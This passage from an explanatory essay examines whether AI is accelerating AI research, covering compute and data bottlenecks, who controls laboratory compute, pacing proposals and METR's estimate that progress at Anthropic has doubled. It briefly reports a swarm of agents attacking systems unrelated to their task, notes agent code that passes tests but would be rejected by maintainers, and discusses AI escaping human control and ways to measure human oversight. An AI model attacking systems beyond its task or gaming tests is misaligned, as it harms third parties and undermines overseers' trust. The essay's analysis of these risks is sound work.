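That argument fails if experiments have to be close to frontier size. The company will normally use the more efficient method to train a more capable model with all its training compute, so its next round of near-frontier experiments needs as many chips as the last. Whitfill and Wu make this assumption in their second version, where better algorithms therefore don't increase the number of frontier experiments.

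Small experiments avoid the problem only if their results carry over to large models. If researchers can learn about a frontier model from tests a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the experiments it needed kept shrinking relative to frontier models.

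Cheap experiments don't guarantee rapid progress either. In July 2026, METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents seem to have run short of ideas before compute became the limit.

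### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the transfer from small models to large ones as a crux in the debate over a software explosion. The most detailed evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

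The researchers began by removing improvements from a small modern model, such as its activation functions and its optimiser, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined saving was only a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for other advances, including better datasets, brought the total to about 76, so the efficiency of small models had evidently increased by far less than a factor of 22,000.

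Gundlach and colleagues then compared network designs at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. In their smaller runs, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder target. They extrapolated the gap to a factor of 77 at 2017 levels of compute and 352 at 2023 levels. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions could therefore have come from using one invention at increasing scale.

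Another large gain came from dividing compute differently between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. An influential rule from 2020 favoured large models, partly because it was based on tests of small ones only. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases both in equal proportion, and by 2023 it had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues can explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or nearly twelve doublings. The Chinchilla rule and the transformer together account for about ten of those doublings, or 88 per cent.

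Researchers could have found the transformer with small experiments, since it was already several times better in them. But small experiments wouldn't have revealed the mistake in the old rules for dividing compute, because the old and new rules give nearly the same efficiency at that size. An AI researcher limited to small experiments could likewise miss the methods that matter most at full size.

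Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, calls the extrapolation heroic because the largest LSTM runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the results are applied. Small changes in the fitted curves also affect the total. Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930 in a conference version of the paper, about twice the later figure, though the share that depends on scale stayed close to 90 per cent. Researchers have also put less effort into tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so LSTMs may have looked worse than they had to.

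Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the paper's first version to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved on fixed compute. Efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025, as training runs grew. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which is tiny by today's standards, efficiency would have doubled every thirteen months, and most of that gain would have come from the transformer alone.

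According to the notes, Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect. They assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Other studies put the gain at 7-fold or 20-fold in large runs and found that it grows with compute. The evidence is less clear for reinforcement learning, which seems to work poorly on very small models because they succeed too rarely to learn from it. Nobody has measured how its benefit changes with scale at the frontier.

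If half of past progress depended on larger training runs, estimates of the returns to software research, *r*, are too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson's 2022 best guess for *r* would fall from 2 to 1, the threshold for acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that the same halving "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

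Another correction goes in the other direction. Many estimates of *r* assume that AI software improves threefold a year, but Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is tenfold. His error bars run from twofold to fiftyfold, and the faster rate may be partly due to growing compute. After weighing both corrections, he thought an explosion less likely than before, but he still put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at about 15 per cent.

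Past algorithms may also have favoured large scale because companies were scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company that couldn't get more chips would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. They illustrate the pessimistic view with a model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising efficiency further to 1,000 adds nothing.

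That reply is reasonable, but little evidence supports it so far. Universities have had strong reason to find methods that work on small budgets, yet Gundlach and colleagues measured only modest gains at small scale. Millions of AI researchers might do better. They would also start with far more compute than any university has, and Forethought suggests that each new level of compute may let researchers find algorithms they could not have found with less.

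### The case for a data bottleneck

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts the model Qwen3, trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, with the older Llama 2, trained mostly on random web pages. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models on each year's public dataset with each year's published training recipe, from 2019 to 2025, and scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

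Most of those datasets were different selections from the same crawl of the web, so selection must eventually stop helping. Patel and Han also think careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. They didn't test synthetic data. Their result doesn't show that automation would stall. As Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them, AI researchers could easily improve datasets by training models on different mixtures and comparing the scores.

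The harder problem is data that nobody has recorded. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 newsletter article, gives the sceptics' case. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues that AI research involves many skills that people learn only through experience, from research taste to running a huge computing cluster. Better learning algorithms can't extract those skills from data that doesn't exist. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each action, Reed expects that the first round of recordings would take months and then fail. The companies would also have to learn how to use such data. He thinks such delays would add several years to a takeoff.

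Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments for frontier companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human experts holds the work back. His company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there aren't many to hire. If companies go too fast, he warned, "you'll just produce slop". He is describing current practice, so his evidence doesn't show what happens once AI can design such environments as well as his experts can.

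### Why Forethought expects only a delay

Forethought partly agrees with this argument. It thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly to new tasks. But it argues that once AI can do the research, a lack of data will slow an explosion without preventing it.

The amount of data matters least in this argument, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in any number of experiments. Data quality is a harder problem because companies now improve it largely by drawing on human skill, for example by paying former bankers to build financial models. Once AI surpasses the best people, it has to produce better examples than any person could, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. This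 is possible because checking a solution is often easier than finding it.

New methods create another problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax." Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, its successors will have only a few AI-written papers to learn from, and current models need far more examples than people do. AI could briefly speed up research, then fall back below human level at working with its own inventions. Its developer would have to generate a lot of practice material or find a way for models to learn from less.

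Forethought thinks poor data would slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise need four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If poor data makes each step take 50 per cent longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks. Progress still accelerates, but the whole process takes two and a half months longer. Forethought would be surprised if poor data made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

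The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the handicap stays the same. In this example, the handicap would have to be four times as large in the second step as in the first before progress stopped accelerating. That seems unlikely over two steps. But if each step were only a little shorter than the last, a small increase in the handicap would be enough to stop the acceleration. The handicap could grow if each new method moved AI research further from what people have written about and models didn't get better at learning from a few examples.

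A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the related objection that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so an AI that needs vast numbers of examples may lose its taste whenever the field moves on. Acceleration might then have to wait until AI can learn from about as little data as a person. If so, the data problem would mostly delay the start of an explosion, and Forethought already allows for a long delay before one.

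Data could still limit AI's usefulness outside the laboratory. According to Transformer, Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Forethought replies that the method used to train a network transfers well to new tasks, even though the network itself often doesn't. AlphaZero, for example, learned both chess and Go with the same algorithm. If AI research produces an efficient enough learning method, AI could learn each occupation from recordings of a thousand people working for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

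That forecast assumes that companies will share their data and that the recordings capture what matters. For skills whose results take years to appear, such as treating a chronic illness, the data shortage could last much longer than a year.

### When the stock of chips keeps growing

The calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed, which no frontier company plans to do. If *σ* is 0.5 and AI labour is practically unlimited, research effort stays at twice the level of experiment compute. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, research effort does too, which is about the growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume for the period before coding agents took off. Full automation would then cause a jump in the pace of progress, but the pace would return to roughly its old rate as ideas became harder to find. This would be a cap in the full sense, and the result would look much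 like Lambert's forecast.

If *σ* is one or more, a shortage of experiments slows a takeoff by making each increase in labour less productive, but it doesn't cap research effort. Existing estimates can't show which case is right, and the answer may change as AI gets better at learning from small experiments.

Scale-dependent algorithms would cap how capable a model can become on a given amount of training compute. A company with faster research would reach that cap sooner and then have to wait for more chips. A lack of data seems more likely to delay progress than to cap it, at least within AI research, because a company can produce more data with time and compute. But producing data uses chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a severe data shortage would also worsen the compute bottleneck.

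## Who decides how laboratories spend their compute

Someone has to decide how a company uses its chips, however many it has. Lambert's third friction is that people make this decision, partly for financial and political reasons, and that better models won't change that.

In March, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the friction over who decides how laboratories spend their compute was insubstantial, and he thought AI was unlikely to get billions of dollars of compute for end-to-end experiments. By September, he considered this friction a major factor and doubted that research could keep its share of compute, especially at companies planning to go public.

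### Where the chips go

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies split their research compute between final training runs, which produce the released models, and all earlier work.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
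| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent the other 90 per cent on trial runs of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the amount of computation used to train each released model and assumptions about chip prices and how fully the chips were used.

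These shares are rough. Excluding the Hailuo family of models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent. The OpenAI figures rely on spending projections reported in the press, which Epoch AI calls quite uncertain. The table measures spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for less than 90 per cent of OpenAI's computation.

Still, most research compute seems to go to many experiments that are each much smaller than a final run. A company can therefore gradually hand over much of its research compute to AI without ever letting AI decide on a final run.

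Growing compute budgets weaken Lambert's point about billions of dollars. In March he put the cost of the agents' local optimisations at under $1 million a day, which is at most $365 million a year, or about 7 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. But OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Giving agents $1 billion a year for their own experiments would take only 2 per cent of that.

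### Contests over chips

Lambert is right that the division of compute is political. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month that the team never received the share OpenAI had promised.

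Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that top executives decided how to split the chips between research and products, and the heads of research then divided their share among the teams. He said dividing up the chips was painful because so many of the competing proposals were good.

The dispute over the safety team shows that even a public promise may not protect a team's compute from other demands. But that team's work brought in no revenue and was hard to score. Agents that make training cheaper produce savings that can be measured, so it should be easier to justify giving them compute.

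Sometimes a company decides that its chips are worth more rented to a competitor than used in-house. SpaceX develops its own AI models, but it rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX can't run its own experiments on the chips it rents out, however good its models are at designing experiments.

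### Research at a listed company

Anthropic published its share-offering document on 26 October and listed on the Nasdaq in November, which provides a test case for Lambert's doubt about listed companies. Forlini reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year.

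If both articles measure cost the same way, subtraction shows that Anthropic earned about $1.40 for every dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter. In the next quarter it earned about $2.10. The company says it is focused on improving this ratio further. It could do so by charging customers more, serving them more cheaply, or spending less on research, which earns nothing in the quarter when the company pays for it. These totals don't separate research from serving customers, so we can't tell from them whether research's share has fallen.

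Research compute can grow even as its share of total compute falls. If a company triples its compute in a year while research's share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, its research compute still doubles. Anthropic's spending on compute rose by about two-thirds between the first and second quarters, even though that spending was a much smaller share of revenue. For the effect Lambert describes to slow AI progress much, research's share would have to fall almost as fast as total compute grows.

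Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* supports Lambert. The consultancy expects the listing to force Anthropic to choose between funding new technology, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results for public investors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the offering document as a plan to get ahead through recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't "close the loop". Investors who believe that have a reason to want more research. Mowshowitz also expects the founders to keep control through a special share, which would make it hard for impatient shareholders to cut the research budget.

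A fall in demand could even help research for a while. Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure, under contracts that last up to twenty years. If customers use less than it expects, the company still has to pay for much of that capacity, and experiments are an obvious use for the spare chips. Research is most likely to lose compute when demand exceeds supply, because each chip used for an experiment could instead serve a paying customer. Anthropic's suppliers may also cause shortages, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all need compute for their own AI products.

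### Two days of approval

A small friction can become a large one. In a hypothetical research cycle, a team spends 10 days thinking about and preparing an experiment, 10 days running it and 2 days waiting for managers to approve the compute.

| | Thinking | Running | Approval | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 days | 10 days | 2 days | 22 days | 1 |
| Thinking becomes ten times faster | 1 day | 10 days | 2 days | 13 days | 1.7 |
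| Runs also become five times faster | 1 day | 2 days | 2 days | 5 days | 4.4 |
| Managers no longer approve each cycle | 1 day | 2 days | None | 3 days | 7.3 |

Approval takes 9 per cent of the cycle at first and 40 per cent after the other stages speed up, although managers take no longer than before. Lambert's two judgements of this friction, that it is insubstantial and that it is a major factor, could therefore each be right at a different speed of research. He doesn't give this as his reason for changing his mind.

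The delay may also grow. Suppose one manager approves the work of ten teams and spends half a day on each team's proposal, or five days per cycle. A 22-day cycle leaves the manager 17 days for other work, but in a 5-day cycle the reviews take up every working day. If research speeds up any further, proposals start to queue and the wait grows beyond two days.

A company can reduce this delay by approving budgets instead of individual experiments. If managers gave a team enough compute for five cycles at a time, the average cycle would take 3.4 days and research would run 6.5 times as fast as at the start. At a rival that still approved every experiment, it would run only 4.4 times as fast. Competition therefore pushes companies to delegate approval as soon as it becomes the main delay, which is the best reply to Lambert's claim that the friction is permanent. People could keep the final say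 over budgets permanently while making fewer and fewer of the decisions about how to spend them.

### What companies have handed over so far

Most evidence of delegation to AI concerns work that is easy to undo. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. Engineers can reverse a bad code change, but they can't recover the compute used in a failed training run.

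Anthropic has also built software that assigns each job to a particular supplier's chips. This cuts costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. As Forlini describes it, though, the software doesn't make the harder decision of which jobs should get chips at all.

AI is getting better at the judgement that harder decision requires. Claude's record against human researchers on research decisions and the TasteVal results both suggest that managers would lose little by following a good model's advice on many experiments. But OpenAI says people still decide whether to commit compute to its large runs.

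Companies will probably let AI make decisions about small experiments first and final runs last. Small experiments take up most research compute, but a manager who lets an agent spend $10,000 on a bad one has made only a small mistake. If a final run takes a tenth of the year's research compute, a company would want to review the decision for several days, even if AI gave better advice than any employee.

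### Slowing down on purpose

Lambert treats human control of compute as an unavoidable feature of organisations. Some companies now also use it deliberately to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

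He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders check it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law that includes a speed limit on AI research done by AI. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*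 (2026).

The 14-day wait sets Anthropic's research back by less than 14 days per model, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research one and a half times as fast, work that takes 14 days with the old model would take a little over nine with the new one, so the company loses less than five days. At the same speedup, a 90-day wait would set it back 30 days.

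Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI is six generations from escaping human control and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives the world an extra 84 days. If research instead continues with the older model at two-thirds of the speed, the gain is only 28 days, so his estimate understates his case, at least at the present speed of research.

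The more a new model speeds up research, the more a wait before using it delays progress. If the model made research ten times as fast, a 14-day wait would delay research by almost 13 days and a 90-day wait by 81. A 90-day wait between finishing a model and using it for research also means that improvements can pass from one model to the next at most about four times a year, compared with 26 times for a 14-day wait. Training a frontier model takes far longer than two weeks, so the 14-day wait would rarely be the limiting factor for a company.

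The six-week delay is a bigger setback. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, and more than a hundred others are due to follow. Safety and security work is exempt from the 14-day wait, so the new model can start on those tasks immediately.

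These steps are evidence against the idea that competition always weakens approval requirements. Anthropic chose to slow down in the same month that it went public. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors will accept. But the company chose 14 days for itself and 60 to 90 days for everyone, and the gap suggests how much delay it thinks it can accept alone.

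Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to leaving the decision with the companies at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's own company was winning that race. A voluntary slowdown lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Under the law Amodei proposes, government or licensed testers could block training inside a company as well as public releases. Human approval would then be a lasting friction, because no company could gain an advantage by dropping it.

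### A threshold for pace and measures of control

Anthropic's scaling policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do, has a threshold for automated AI research. As Chan and colleagues quote it, the threshold is based on compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on how one measures the company's recent acceleration.

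The threshold concerns the pace of progress, not who controls the research. In the hypothetical cycle, research runs at 4.4 times its old speed while managers still approve every experiment, so someone worried about losing control of AI would need to track both how fast research moves and who controls it.

Chan and colleagues propose several ways to find out who makes the decisions. Each time a company launches a large run or divides compute among its teams, it could ask the people involved whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation they adopted almost unchanged. It could build these questions into the sign-off process, so that people answer them just after making the decision. Researchers may still understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

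A company could also list what its AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a training run or changing production code. Chan and colleagues warn that such a list may not match practice, because exceptions may be easy to get and approval may be perfunctory. A manager who accepts every proposal within a minute isn't really using the authority to refuse. To check for this, a laboratory could mix a few deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and count how many its managers reject.

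Two of the proposed measures track spending. The first is how compute is divided among pretraining, experiments, internal agents and customers. If internal agents' share grew relative to customers', AI would probably be doing more of the research. The second is compute's share of all research spending, which should rise as AI replaces paid staff, though it also rises when chips get more expensive. These figures would also help test Lambert's doubt about research's share. Companies regard them as commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

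Measuring how much control people have doesn't settle how much they should keep. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has published figures on AI's role in its research and on its ability to oversee its agents, but as of October it had not said what levels of those figures would lead it to impose limits.

Measures of automation could also miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues warn that if one human task holds back an otherwise automated process, automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures. Approval is such a task in the invented cycle. It took only 2 of the original 22 days, so if AI took it over, a measure based on the old division of work would rise by just 9 percentage points, but research would go from 4.4 to 7.3 times its original speed. Tracking the time between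 a request for compute and the decision would reveal the change much sooner.

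## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

A company can count its agents and lines of code, but those counts don't show whether its models are improving any faster. Until November 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on what the companies wrote about themselves. METR then studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled. It is much harder to determine how much of that speedup AI caused than to judge how reliable the estimate is.

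### Eight times as much code

Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, according to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

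Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Engineers also use AI to write code they would once have done without. For example, an engineer may now have Claude build a special tool for a single experiment, which adds many lines of code but saves perhaps an hour.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to estimate productivity from the eightfold increase anyway. He assumed that each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones, and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on how much coding contributes to that output. If code has a weight of one-third and everything else has two-thirds, output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code doubles output. If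 half of the new code is padding, the true increase in code is fourfold, and output rises by only about 60 per cent.

Other Anthropic figures show even larger gains. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody thinks Anthropic's overall progress sped up nearly that much. All these figures are Anthropic's own and unaudited.

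Staff surveys have problems too. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that an employee survey about Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how badly calibrated people are on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

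METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. More important for what came later, METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR's own list of what it studied, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding the company up, and forecasts for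 a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had no access to the unreleased models and didn't ask to try them. METR did learn when each model became available to most employees. That date matters because a model may help with research for months before its release, and some models are never released. Someone who measures progress by public launch dates can therefore miss a change in pace or notice it late.

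The main measurement was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year and the earlier one at about 15. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR as saying that the past year seems to have brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

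| Basis for the estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because judging whether one model has improved twice as much as another depends on how much harder some tasks are than others. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone give no reason to prefer 1.9 to a much smaller number.

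METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make the doubling partly an illusion. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

Benchmarks also measure only well-specified tasks. A March study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. If models have improved faster at passing tests than at useful work, progress on the AECI overstates how much more useful they have become.

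### What readers have to take on trust

METR's overall judgement therefore relies on more than the benchmarks, and most of the other evidence is secret. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but could not show the redacted material. Much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Most but not all of the METR team settled on a doubling.

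Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and it had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. Its conclusion was also less flattering to the company than Anthropic's own. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI's speed-up was significant but less than twofold. A confidential version of Anthropic's report was less definite. Brinsa writes that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. According to Chan and Huamani, METR thought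 the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

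### How much of the doubling is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this estimate was subjective. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would have added 80 per cent of the old pace and other causes 20 per cent. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

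Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay quotes a third as writing, "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". Because that factor is redacted, readers can't judge how plausible the explanation is.

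*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lambert would expect otherwise, but Anthropic redacted the analysis here too. The finding also covers only a year, and a shortage of experiment compute that begins to slow progress when research labour is a hundred times its old level could go unnoticed when it is ten times.

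None of this shows AI improving itself without human help. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon do so.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra's estimate that AI has speeded up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold comes from a chain of three steps, each with its own assumption.

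Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute, which together determine how capable a model is. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. If algorithms and compute each used to supply half, algorithms must now contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5 for total progress to double from 1 to 2, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must now improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the doubling and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

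Next she assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of one. Progress in algorithms then rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold rise in progress requires roughly four to nine times as much labour. The table shows how much the result depends on that elasticity. The weights stay equal, the growth of compute is unchanged, and algorithms are assumed to improve in direct proportion to research effort.

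| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | Labour needed for 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 0.83 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 6 times |

Assuming that progress is directly proportional to research effort is generous, because researchers may duplicate some of one another's work. If they do, doubling research effort brings less than twice the progress, and the uplift must be larger. With an exponent of 0.7 on research effort, Cotra's four- to ninefold range becomes seven- to 23-fold.

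Her last step accounts for discoveries getting harder to find, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months at that pace, the required uplift is about ten.

The true figure could be much smaller, because the calculation treats AI purely as extra labour. AI can also choose better experiments, which has the same effect as adding compute. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 had a 2.3-fold advantage over the best experts. If each chip now produces 2.3 times as much useful evidence, a threefold speed-up in algorithms needs only about four times the labour instead of nine. The real advantage is probably smaller than 2.3, because TasteVal's tasks are much tidier than Anthropic's research, but there may still be some advantage.

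Cotra notes that the figure of ten is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported. The agreement adds little support, because the twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. A few months earlier, METR had rejected a more formal survey at the same company as poorly calibrated.

Even so, the gap between ten and two is a rough measure of how lossy the process is. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is only 30 per cent of a tenfold gain, so about 70 per cent of the extra labour's potential is lost before it reaches the finished models. Some is lost to waiting for experiments and some to harder discoveries. The rest is lost because part of progress comes from training compute, which adding researchers doesn't increase.

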